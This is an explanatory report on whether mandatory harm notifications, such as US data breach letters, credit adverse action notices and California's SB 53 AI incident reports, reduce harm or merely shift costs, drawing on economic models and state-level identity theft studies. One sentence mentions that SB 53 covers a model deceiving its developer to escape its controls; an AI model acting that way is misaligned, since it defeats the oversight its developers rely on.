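# Do Mandatory Harm Notifications Improve the Behavior of Deployed Automated Systems?

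## What a harm notification is and how it could change behavior

A harm notification is a message that an organization must send by law when one of its systems has harmed people, exposed them to harm or made a decision against them. The organization that runs the system, called the operator, may have to send an affected-party notice to the people concerned, an incident report to a public authority, or both. Such laws apply to a retailer when a hacker steals its customers' card numbers, a bank when it rejects a loan application and, more recently, a company when its AI model has caused a death.

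Legislatures usually defend these duties on the grounds that recipients can act on the notice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 446* (2025), described the state's breach notices as a way for consumers to protect their personal information and guard against identity theft. Lawmakers may also hope that operators will take more care to avoid failures if they have to admit them. Neither result is certain, because a notice goes out after the event and many recipients may ignore it. The legal fees, credit monitoring and settlements that follow can also move money between parties without preventing further harm. Data are needed to determine whether notification reduces harm or mainly changes who pays for it.

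Breach notices and credit denial notices have the longest record on whether notification changes behavior. US lenders have had to explain refusals of credit since the 1970s, and companies that lose control of personal data have had to tell the people affected since 2003, first in California and later in every state. Duties specific to AI are much newer; California passed its law on AI incident reports only in 2025. Because breach laws spread from state to state over fifteen years, researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet. The credit rules are federal and allow no such comparison, but they are a close precedent for notices about AI decisions because lenders have decades of experience explaining refusals, often ones based on a statistical score.

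### How breach laws spread

California's law came after a break-in at the state government. In April 2002 a hacker broke into payroll computers that held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees, who reportedly did not find out for two months, as InformationWeek recounted shortly before the law took effect. The governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. Other states then passed their own versions. South Dakota and Alabama were the last two, a week apart in March 2018, as the law firm McDonald Hopkins noted in *50 out of 50*.

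The European Union first required telecommunications providers to report data breaches in 2009. It extended the duty to organizations in general through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 33 requires an organization to tell its national data protection authority about a breach, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the organization to tell the people affected as well when the risk to them is likely to be high. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) describes these rules in detail.

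### The parts of a notification duty

Every notification duty specifies who must notify whom, what triggers the notice, when it is due, what it must contain, and the penalty for failing to send it. A company in California can face three duties that differ on almost all of these points. The first comes from the state's breach notification law, and GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text. The second is the adverse action notice, which a US lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. Ammermann's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (2013) sets out the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The newest is the incident report required by SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI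 Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarizes what the report must contain.

| | Breach notification law (California) | Adverse action notice (US) | AI incident report (California, SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notifies | Business that owns or licenses the data | Creditor | Developer of a frontier model |
| Whom | Affected residents; also the Attorney General if they number more than 500 | Applicant or account holder | State Office of Emergency Services |
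| Trigger | An outsider obtains, or appears to have obtained, readable personal data | Refusal of credit or worse terms | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury |
| Deadline | 30 days from discovery; 15 more for the Attorney General's copy | 30 days after a complete application | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
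| Content | What happened, which data, whom to contact | Principal reasons, or the right to ask for them | Date and nature of the incident, any link to use of a frontier model |
| Penalty for silence | Civil penalties or private remedies | Private suits and regulators' enforcement under the ECOA | Civil penalty, which the Attorney General enforces |

The trigger probably matters most for behavior, since it often leaves the first judgment to the party with the most to lose. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), Kesari describes state laws as ranging from those that require notice whenever the operator is aware of a breach to those that require it only if the operator believes harm is likely. Most states have some form of low-risk exemption. New Jersey excuses a business that establishes that misuse of the data "is not reasonably possible" and keeps a written record of that finding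 for five years. California has no low-risk exemption, but its law excludes encrypted data unless the intruder also took the key.

Triggers also differ on whether harm must already have occurred. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the "serious incident" an operator must report under the EU's AI Act is one that has already led to death, serious damage or a violation of rights. SB 53 also covers some near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

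Who sends a notification affects how quickly it arrives and whether recipients recognize the sender. Under the GDPR, a cloud storage firm that loses its clients' data must tell the clients, who then tell the people affected. Direct notice would be quicker, but Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that the storage firm may not know who those people are, and that they may never have heard of the firm. Similarly, the AI developer that must file a report under SB 53 may not operate the product in which its model caused damage.

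Vague deadlines have worked poorly. Until 2025 California required only notice "without unreasonable delay", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that many of the roughly 240 large breaches reported to the Attorney General in the first half of that year became known more than a year after outsiders first reached the data. Firm deadlines also have drawbacks. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite US evidence that companies on average took all the time the law allowed before telling the people affected. Very short deadlines produce reports with little detail, which is why the GDPR lets an organization report the breach first and send the details later.

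States disagree about what recipients of a breach letter should be told. California requires headings such as "What Happened?" and "What You Can Do". Massachusetts, as Kesari notes, forbids disclosing in the letter how the breach occurred or how many people it involved, on the theory that such details cause needless alarm. Residents of Boston and Los Angeles can therefore receive quite different letters about the same breach, and research that studies breach laws as a single treatment averages over these differences.

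### Four routes from a notice to less harm

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues list six rationales for breach notices, from self-protection to better statistics. If the question is only whether notices reduce harm, the six rationales amount to four possible mechanisms. Each would produce a different pattern in the data, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

**Recipients protect themselves.** Someone who learns of a breach can change a password, block a card or freeze a credit file so that nobody can open an account in their name. Under the FCRA, a rejected borrower has 60 days from the notice to get a free copy of the credit report behind the refusal, and can dispute errors in it. Such mitigation limits damage after the event, but it cannot help with harms the recipient cannot undo, such as the exposure of a medical record. If this route works, an appreciable number of recipients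 should act on their notices, and those who act, or who hear sooner, should lose less than similar people who do not, even if the number of breaches stays the same.

**Customers leave.** An operator that expects to lose business after a notice has a reason to take more care to prevent the event, an effect called deterrence. This requires customers to have an alternative and be able to tell whether it is safer. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues doubt both conditions. People cannot easily leave an employer or a university over a breach, and a social network is of little use to them without their friends. From a notice, they learn about one failure at one company, but not how well its rivals guard their data. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues do cite a US study in which hospitals lost a significant number of patients over the long term where alternatives were available. This mechanism hardly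 applies to credit denials, because the lender has already turned the customer away. Evidence for it would be lasting losses of customers at operators that notify, compared with similar operators that had nothing to report, followed by greater care among operators exposed to that risk.

**Courts and regulators impose costs.** People who receive a notice learn that they may have a claim, and regulators learn where to look. After Uber's data breach, a joint investigation by state attorneys general ended in a $148 million settlement. The ECOA notice has a related purpose, because a lender that must give reasons finds it harder to hide discrimination. Lawsuits and fines alone would not show that this mechanism improves behavior. Careless operators would also have to bear higher costs than careful ones, and operators would have to take more care in response. Verstraete and Zarsky, two legal scholars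 whose argument both Kesari and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues discuss, doubt the first condition. A company with poor security may never suffer a breach, while one that invested heavily in security may suffer one through bad luck and be penalized for it.

**Authorities learn and warn others.** An agency that receives reports from hundreds of operators can notice patterns that a single operator could miss, such as repeated thefts of unencrypted laptops in one sector, and warn everyone in that sector. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for AI incident reporting largely because it would help regulators, industry and users learn in this way. After a warning, similar incidents would become less frequent, mostly at operators other than the one that reported. This benefit depends on how the authority uses and shares the reports. California publishes sample letters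 from its larger data breaches, but SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The state may still share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

### Harm, reported harm and shifted costs

Most studies of notification count reports, and a count of reports can move for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together: how readily people notice and report an incident, how widely the systems are in use, and how much harm each use does. As a rough identity:

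reported harm = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that someone reports

A notification duty may reduce the number of crimes while increasing the share that victims report. Suppose a state has 1,000 identity thefts a year and victims report 20 percent of them, which gives 200 reports. A new law cuts thefts by a quarter, to 750, but the notification letters it requires also prompt people to check their accounts, and the share reported rises to 30 percent. Reports increase to 225 even though the law prevented 250 thefts.

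European figures suggest how large the reporting term can be. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues calculate that, under the same regulation and over the same period, the Netherlands recorded about 15,400 breach notifications per 100,000 firms and Italy about 140. Dutch firms are unlikely to have been a hundred times less secure. They note that a high count can reflect better detection and a business culture that prefers to over-report. A constant bias does little damage to comparisons over time, since it affects earlier and later counts alike, but notification laws may themselves change the bias.

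The US data on identity theft have a milder form of the same weakness. Researchers mostly rely on complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database run by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. Victims report only a fraction of thefts, and agencies in about half the states send complaints directly to the database, so those states probably look worse than they are. Kesari considers whether notices increase reporting and finds no strong evidence that they do.

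Cost shifting means that a different party bears the loss while the total harm stays the same, so even perfect crime statistics would not reveal it. California requires a company that was the source of a breach involving Social Security numbers to make any identity theft protection it offers free for at least a year. A customer who would have bought that service saves the fee and the company pays it, but the thief still has the number. This may be fairer, and a company that foresees the expense may take more care next time, in which case the shifted cost does deter harm. But the payment alone cannot establish that. To show that harm fell, a study has to measure total losses, or at least the frequency of the events that cause them, and not only how much victims recovered.

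### Comparing places with and without a law

Identity theft rises and falls for many reasons besides notification laws, so even a reliable count of harm is not enough to measure a law's effect. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a law with the change over the same period in a group that is not. Kesari illustrates it with Colorado, which adopted a breach notification law, and New Mexico, which was one of the last states to adopt one and had none at the time. The figures are identity theft reports per 100,000 people.

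| | 2006 (before) | 2007 (after) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89.0 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83.0 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Difference in the changes | | | −8.0 |

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the law, Colorado's rate would have risen by 4.5 reports per 100,000 people, as New Mexico's did. Colorado would then have reached 97, but it recorded 89, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer reports per 100,000 people. Colorado's change over time, taken alone, would put the effect at 3.5 fewer reports. Comparing the two states only in 2007 could suggest that the law had failed, because Colorado still had the higher rate.

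The comparison is valid only if, without the law, the two states would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Kesari gives Arizona and South Dakota as a pair for which it is less plausible. With only two states and two years, any local event, such as one large fraud ring in Albuquerque, could be mistaken for an effect of Colorado's law. The example illustrates the calculation and is not evidence about breach laws.

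Synthetic control relies less on a single neighboring state for comparison. For each state that adopts a law, the researcher builds a weighted average of states that have not, choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the adopting state's record in the years before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the state and that average after adoption. Kesari uses a version designed for laws adopted at different times and finds that the effects vary by provision, with some the opposite of what was intended.

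The method requires several years of data from before a state's law took effect and other states that still have no such law. California acted so early that Kesari has too few prior years to include its 2003 law, the original breach statute. By the time Alabama legislated, no states were left for comparison. Spillovers are also a problem for either method. A national company that tightens its security because of one state's law protects customers in other states too, so the comparison states also improve and the estimate understates the law's effect.

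Reports could also fall either because customers froze their credit or because companies encrypted their files. A state's total would drop in both cases, so identifying the cause requires evidence of what customers and companies each did.

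## When notification should reduce harm and when it should only move costs

An operator decides how much to spend on safety by comparing the price of each safeguard with the losses it expects to avoid for itself. If most of the damage falls on other people, it will skip safeguards whose benefit to society exceeds their price. A notice can lead to lost customers and lawsuits, which make the operator bear more of the damage. Whether it then takes more care depends on how much more it bears and on what the available safeguards cost.

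### A worked example

Suppose an online retailer can buy a safeguard for $1 million a year that cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10 percent to 6 percent. A breach causes $40 million in losses, and the retailer bears 10 percent of that, or $4 million, by refunding some of its customers. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by $1.6 million a year (4 percent of $40 million), so society gains if the retailer buys it. But the retailer would save only $160,000 a year (4 percent of $4 million), so it does not buy the safeguard.

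A notification law then makes each breach more expensive for the retailer. The table shows a small and a large increase.

| Retailer's cost per breach | Its yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it buy? | Expected yearly losses from breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million (no law) | $0.16 million | No | $4.0 million |
| $8 million | $0.32 million | No | $4.0 million |
| $30 million | $1.2 million | Yes | $2.4 million |

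At $8 million per breach, the retailer pays twice as much and its customers may recover more, but breaches remain just as frequent and damaging. The retailer buys the safeguard only if a breach costs it at least $25 million, because 4 percent of that is $1 million, the safeguard's annual price. If the safeguard cost $300,000 a year, the increase to $8 million would be enough to make the retailer buy it. The same law can therefore deter some failures and only shift the cost of others.

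The retailer's extra costs also include both compensation, which moves money to its customers, and expenses such as postage and lawyers' time, which use up resources. At $30 million per breach, the safeguard avoids $1.6 million in losses a year and costs $1 million, for a net gain to society of $600,000. If the law also added $10 million in postage, legal work and similar expenses to each breach, a 6 percent yearly chance of paying them would cancel that gain.

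Economists disagree about how much of the losses operators would bear without a law. *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches* puts the annual cost of identity theft and related frauds at $55 billion, of which businesses directly bear $50 billion, and argues that companies already have strong incentives to protect data. A retailer that bore 90 percent of the losses in the example would buy the safeguard without a law. But the $50 billion covers banks, card issuers and merchants together, and the bank that refunds a fraudulent charge is often not the company that lost the card number. Roberds and Schreft (2008), in *Data Breaches and Identity Theft*, model networks that collect personal data and affect one another's losses. Without cooperation, the networks collect too much data and protect it too little. One remedy they analyze is reallocating breach costs,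 which a notice duty may do indirectly.

### When the people affected can also act

Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, combine deterrence with self-protection by recipients in a model they first presented in 2010. The operator begins by choosing how much to spend on prevention. If a breach occurs, the operator and its customers each choose how much effort to put into limiting the damage, and each tries to minimize its own costs:

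operator's cost = prevention + chance of breach × (investigation + disclosure + lost reputation + α × identity theft losses)

customers' cost = chance of breach × (time and effort + (1 − α) × identity theft losses)

Here α is the share of identity theft losses that the operator must cover, from 0 to 1. It cancels out when the two lines are added to give society's cost, because compensation is only a transfer. A higher α still gives the operator more reason to prevent breaches. Higher disclosure costs do too, but they also raise society's cost.

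Romanosky and colleagues find that whoever causes a harm should ideally pay part of its cost but not all (α strictly between 0 and 1), because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves. A standard remedy in economics would charge the full cost, setting α at 1. Actual compensation is usually well below the full loss because, as they note, state laws typically let victims recover only part of their financial loss and generally nothing for their time.

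The retailer example shows why full compensation can backfire. Suppose customers who hear of a breach can cut the losses from $40 million to $32 million by freezing credit files and changing passwords, which takes time worth $1 million. The totals below include the safeguard and the customers' time, but not the cost of the notices.

| Rule | Does the retailer buy the safeguard? | Do customers act? | Society's yearly cost |
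|---|---|---|---|
| No notice; retailer bears 10% | No | No | $4.00 million |
| Notice; retailer bears 10% | No | Yes | $3.30 million |
| Notice; retailer bears 80% | Yes | Yes | $2.98 million |
| Notice; retailer bears 100% | Yes | No | $3.40 million |

Full compensation is slightly worse here than a notice that doesn't make the retailer more careful. With these numbers, both parties act only if the retailer's share is between about 78 and 87 percent, which is a narrow range for any legislature to hit.

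### Too many notices

Recipients can also take more care than the risk justifies. Suppose freezing a credit file takes time a recipient values at $20 and prevents a possible loss of $1,000. A freeze is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss exceeds 2 percent. If the chance is 0.5 percent, 1,000 recipients who freeze their files spend time worth $20,000 to avoid $5,000 in losses.

Needless notices can also make people ignore the important ones. Suppose nine out of ten letters concern breaches with a 0.5 percent chance of loss and the tenth concerns one with a 10 percent chance. If the letters look alike, the average risk is 1.45 percent, and a sensible recipient throws them all away. After the serious breach, the recipient therefore skips a freeze that would have saved $100 on average for $20 of effort.

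The Cato Institute's *Much Ado About Notification* makes a similar case against mandatory notices. It estimates the average consumer's expected loss from identity theft at about $50 and argues that notification would save considerably less. But that average is a poor guide to the value of a well-targeted notice, because someone whose Social Security number was just stolen may face a much higher risk. *A Bad Education* combines a theory of disclosure with experiments and finds that required disclosures about privacy practices are usually wasteful and may alarm consumers unduly. Those disclosures describe what a company routinely does with data, so the finding applies to breach letters only if people react to both in similar ways.

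A low-risk exemption reduces needless notices, but it lets the operator assess the risk, and the operator would often prefer not to notify anyone. The GDPR partly addresses this problem. It requires organizations to report moderate-risk breaches only to the authority, and, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain, the authority can order an organization to tell the people affected if it has not done so.

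### The incentive not to look

So far we have assumed that the retailer knows about every breach. Romanosky and colleagues likewise leave undisclosed breaches out of their model. In practice, a duty to notify usually depends on what the operator knows. The GDPR's 72-hour notification period, for example, starts when the organization has "become aware" of the breach. An operator that does not look for breaches may therefore never have to report one.

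In the earlier case, a breach that the retailer reports costs it $30 million. Assume that a breach it never notices still costs it $4 million, ignoring any action by customers. If the retailer detects half of its breaches, the average breach costs it $17 million. The safeguard then saves it $680,000 a year, so it does not buy it. Even with 80 percent detection, the saving is $992,000, just short of the price.

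Now suppose someone offers the retailer a free monitoring tool that would raise its detection rate from 50 to 90 percent. With the tool, the retailer would buy the safeguard, because its expected cost would be $2.64 million with the safeguard and $2.74 million without it. Society's yearly cost would fall from $4 million to $3.4 million. But the retailer's expected cost without the tool is only $1.7 million, so it does better by declining the tool.

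Operators do have other reasons to look for breaches, such as stopping an intruder before more damage occurs. Those that don't look may still find out from others. Romanosky and colleagues mention that a payment processor alerted Neiman Marcus to its breach and law enforcement alerted Target.

Economists have studied the same incentive in product testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to cause. That cost is crucial. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assumed that sellers could learn about their products for free. According to a working-paper version of Polinsky and Shavell's article (2006), such sellers acquire the information and disclose all of it even without a legal requirement, because buyers know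 it was free and would take silence as a sign of bad news. Even full disclosure may be undesirable in that model, because information can have negative value to consumers.

When testing costs money, customers cannot tell whether a silent firm found bad results or never tested. Without a disclosure duty, firms therefore announce good results and withhold bad ones. With a duty, they must disclose both, so testing is worth less to them and fewer firms do it.

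For example, suppose a product is equally likely to cause no harm or $20 of harm, costs nothing to make, and is worth $15 to each customer if harmless. Of 300 firms, 100 test. Fifty find that their product is harmless and announce it. The other fifty stay silent, as do the 200 that did not test. The average harm from silent firms' products is therefore $12, and customers pay $3 for them. A firm that tests receives either $15 or $3, an average of $9, while one that does not test receives $3, so the test is worth $6 per customer. Under a disclosure duty, customers know that a silent firm has not tested and pay it $5. A firm that tests receives either $15 or nothing, an average of $7.50, so the test is worth $2.50 per customer.

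In this case $2.50 is also what the test is worth to society, because the firm can charge customers everything the product is worth to them. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, made a similar assumption and found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Polinsky and Shavell instead assume that firms charge one price to customers who value the product differently, so the firms usually capture only part of the benefit from testing. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm with a duty to disclose captures exactly half. It then tests too little, and a right to withhold bad results may increase welfare by encouraging more tests. Either rule can be better, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

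Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if owners already know more than buyers before investigating. An operator with suspicious entries in its server logs is in that position.

These models concern the risk of a product before sale, while a harm notification usually follows an event. In the models, the advantage of voluntary disclosure comes from good news, but people gain little from hearing that a company searched for a breach and found none. The case for letting operators keep quiet about breaches is therefore weaker than the case for letting sellers keep quiet about test results. But in both settings, a duty to report what one finds discourages looking.

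Liability can remove much of this problem. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, a disclosure duty then makes no difference, because customers expect full compensation and the firm wants to know the risk to set its price. If customers can also take precautions, the firm has a reason to reveal even bad news, just as a bank that must refund card fraud has a reason to warn its cardholders. The law must still excuse the firm from paying careless customers, or customers would stop taking precautions. But under a negligence rule, a firm that meets the legal standard of care pays nothing, so it again has an incentive not to look for risks.

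### How much auditing a duty needs

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can discover, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information about its risks. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, calculate how often an authority would have to check. They model two identical firms whose breaches can spread to each other. Each firm decides how much to invest in security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority turns reports into advice that makes breaches less likely to spread.

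Reporting has a disclosure cost, made up of paperwork and possible bad publicity. A firm that stays silent avoids this cost unless an audit uncovers the breach, in which case it pays both the disclosure cost and a sanction. It therefore reports only if

chance of an audit ≥ disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + sanction)

If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so the authority there would need about 40,000 audits in each period. A sanction nine times the disclosure cost would reduce that to 8,000. But an audit cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so a heavier sanction also punishes unaware firms more. Without audits, firms with any disclosure cost do not report, however large the fine.

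One advantage of penalizing ignorance is that the retailer no longer gains by failing to look for breaches. Notification raises the retailer's cost per breach by $26 million, to $30 million. With a 50 percent chance of an audit and a $26 million sanction, an unreported breach costs the same on average, whether the retailer concealed it or failed to notice it. The retailer therefore buys the safeguard.

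Laube and Böhme also find that very frequent audits lead firms to spend more on security than is worthwhile. Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), models firms that divide their spending between detection and prevention. In this model, a reporting duty leads firms to spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some enforcement practices can shift priorities toward prevention. Whether a reporting duty makes firms look too hard for incidents or avoid looking therefore depends on enforcement.

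In Laube and Böhme's audit model, mandatory reporting lowers society's costs when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches and the authority's advice is effective. They assume that firms detect 80 percent of breaches, based on a test of intrusion detection systems, and acknowledge a lack of evidence that the advice is effective. They also leave out losses to individuals, so their result applies to reports to authorities and does not establish whether notifying affected parties is worthwhile.

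The GDPR requires organizations to document every breach, including those too minor to report, which gives auditors records to inspect. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that failure to do so can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. These records make concealment riskier, but they leave out any breach the organization never found.

### Predictions that data could test

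Fewer reported breaches could mean that operators take more care or that they look for breaches less. Records of who discovered each breach can help distinguish the two. The table shows what should happen if a notice duty has only one of these effects and outsiders search as hard as before.

| Effect of the duty | Breaches operators find | Breaches outsiders find first | Total loss per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
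| Operators take more care | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Operators look less | Fall | No change or rise | No change or rises |
| Recipients protect themselves | No change | No change | Falls |
| Costs only move | No change | No change | No change |

If notification only moves costs, operators should pay a larger share of the same total loss. Real laws will probably have several effects at once, so recipients could benefit even if the number of breaches stays flat.

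The worked example also implies that notification should change operators' behavior most where it raises their costs most, and little where they already bore most of the losses. An average across all operators could therefore hide a strong effect on a few. Security spending is a poor measure of that effect because, in Romanosky and colleagues' model, operators spend less when their safeguards become more effective. The model also implies that operators will put less effort into limiting damage as the public grows used to breaches and their reputations suffer less.

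If needless notices are a serious problem, recipients should act on a smaller share of letters where the law requires notice of low-risk breaches, even when the breaches compared are equally serious. A lower overall share would not be enough evidence, since people have good reason to ignore a minor breach.

Audits should increase reports to authorities more than higher fines that nobody enforces. Reporting should also be more common where disclosure costs operators little. Laube and Böhme say companies reported many breaches under California's original law because they had few compensation claims to fear. But an operator that loses little by reporting a breach also has little reason to prevent one. If a legislature raises the cost of each notice without adding audits, careful operators are likely to have fewer breaches, while others are likely to conceal more of theirs or stop looking for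 them.

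## Identity theft before and after breach notification laws

Most US breach notification laws aimed mainly to reduce identity theft, so an obvious test is whether fewer people became victims after a state adopted one. Researchers comparing states this way mostly find that reported identity theft fell by 2.5 to 6 percent, although the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their estimates for particular provisions, such as a duty to notify a state regulator, are often larger but less certain.

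### Why the first estimate changed

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, made the first estimate. They grouped victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by half-year from 2002 to 2006, which gave 510 observations for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Their regression, a form of difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes in each half-year, and controls for income, unemployment, population and related laws, such as the right to freeze a credit file. They estimated that breach laws reduced identity theft by 0.05 reports per 100,000 people, a tiny effect that was not statistically significant.

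The estimated reduction in identity theft grew as the researchers added years of data. With data to 2007, they found an average reduction of 2 percent, according to *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier. With data to 2009, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) reported 6.1 percent in the published article. A late manuscript of that article gives 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, so the true effect could be quite small even if their method is sound.

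*Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (Romanosky, 2011) attributes the change to the extra years, which added observations and gave companies and consumers more time to adapt. The change may have come more from additional states adopting laws than from the additional time. At the end of 2006, only 28 states had a law, 16 of which had adopted it that year. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one. The manuscript offers little evidence that the laws became more effective over time. Identity theft reports were about 3 percent lower a year after adoption, but the estimates for six months and for 18 months or more were smaller and not statistically significant.

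The result also depends on how the researchers measure identity theft. The 5.7 percent figure comes from a model of percentage changes in the number of reports. When they use reports per 100,000 people instead, the reduction is about 4.1 percent and meets only a weaker standard of statistical significance. The choice of measure does not explain the early null result, because the 2008 version got much the same result when it tried a similar percentage measure. Nearly all of the later effect comes from the more urban states, where reports fell by about 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent elsewhere. Stricter laws did not reduce reports any more than weaker ones did.

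These estimates would be misleading if states passed these laws because identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues argue that the timing was close to random. Bills took from about two months to two and a half years to go from filing to taking effect, and states with high rates of identity theft were no quicker than others. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage to a series of accidents, including "a spelling error, an afterthought" and a page-three news story.

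However, these checks mainly compare levels of identity theft, and the regression already accounts for differences in levels. Differences in trends would be a bigger problem. In the manuscript's data, states that adopted laws in 2005 had the largest increases in identity theft both before and after adoption. If those increases had other causes, the regression may understate what the laws achieved.

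### Later estimates of the first laws

Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, used FTC complaints from all 50 states for 2005 to 2017 (650 state-years). They first tried difference-in-differences on the number of breaches, but found that the states had not followed parallel trends. They therefore used a Bayesian multilevel model for both breaches and identity theft. This model gives each state and year its own baseline but pulls these baselines toward a common average, which limits the influence of chance fluctuations in any one state. The identity theft model also includes property crime, income and the number of records breached.

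They estimate that adopting a law reduced identity theft reports by 2.5 percent, plus or minus 3 percentage points, a range that includes zero. Property crime was a much stronger predictor. An increase of one percentage point in the property crime rate, which averaged 2.8 percent, was associated with 11 percent more identity theft.

Bisogni and Asghari suggest that their estimate is smaller than the 2011 figure because national companies had already adapted to the early laws. About a third of US firms were in states with a notification law in 2005, and 84 percent were by 2008.

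The evidence for such spillovers is mixed. Romanosky and colleagues tested whether a state's law had less effect once many other states had one, and found no significant difference. Kesari cites research by Jens Frankenreiter that found no similar spillover from the GDPR to US privacy policies, even though US firms that follow the GDPR in Europe could have offered the same terms at home.

The years that Bisogni and Asghari studied may also explain part of the gap. By their count, 27 states had enacted a law by the end of 2006, so for most states their data include at most a year or two from before the law, which is a short baseline for judging what would have happened without it.

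Kesari applies synthetic control to data from 2000 to 2020 and finds that identity theft reports fell by an average of 5.55 percent after a state's first law, close to the 2011 result, though they rose in some states. Kesari suggests that late adopters benefited less and mentions Texas and Florida, where reports rose. But Romanosky and colleagues date both states' laws to 2005, which makes them early adopters. Kesari also concludes that there is "little evidence" that the basic duty to notify affected identity theft, which is hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than 5 percent.

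Greenwood and Vaaler, who mainly studied the number of breaches, found no lasting effect on identity theft. Telang, a co-author of the 2011 article, also co-wrote *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024), which describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled", although its data concern a retailer's sales.

### Which provisions made a difference

An average for all first laws could hide large differences between them. Sullivan and Maniff (2016), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, used data up to 2015 to look for such differences. As Kesari describes their study, they related identity theft reports to the provisions in each state's law, sorted the states into better, mixed and worse groups, and examined which provisions were common in each group. Reports were lower where companies had to notify a regulator or credit bureaus, or where victims could sue.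 They were higher where the law had a low-risk exemption, rules on encrypted data or a deadline. These are correlations, and states that chose different provisions may also have differed in other ways.

In *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?*, Kesari (2022) used synthetic control and consumer complaints to study the effect of California's 2016 disclosure requirements on medical identity theft, in which a thief obtains treatment or medical goods in someone else's name. The 2023 article extends the method to other states and estimates the effect of each provision separately.

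| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change | Mismatch before adoption: average | Mismatch before adoption: state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breach notification law | −4.50 | −5.55 | 0.113 | 0.337 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58 | 0.073 | 0.420 |
| Notice to credit bureaus | −10.43 | −7.71 | 0.021 | 0.562 |
| Fixed deadline | −7.88 | −9.32 | 0.459 | 0.448 |
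| Private right to sue | −3.66 | −3.40 | 0.026 | 0.250 |
| Coverage of encrypted data | −15.65 | −11.46 | 0.030 | 0.247 |
| No low-risk exemption | +5.15 | +4.91 | 0.011 | 0.060 |

The mismatch columns show how far the synthetic comparison differed from the adopting states before the provision took effect. The method has to balance matching each state closely against matching their average closely. Fixed deadlines have by far the worst average match, and by Kesari's dates only seven states had a deadline before 2018.

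None of these estimates comes with a conventional confidence interval. Instead, Kesari ran 500 simulations that assigned imaginary laws to random states at random times. The real estimate lay near the tail of the simulated effects, which suggests that it was not just noise. But Kesari does not report how many of the simulated effects were at least as large, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

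Kesari checked the estimate for notice to a regulator the most. It falls to about 6 percent without the poorly matched states, and to 8.4 percent without the states with extreme results. Arizona is the most extreme, with an estimated drop of more than 100 reports per 100,000 people. Kesari dates Arizona's duty to notify a regulator to August 2018, yet excluded Alabama and Delaware, which introduced the duty the same year, because too little data followed.

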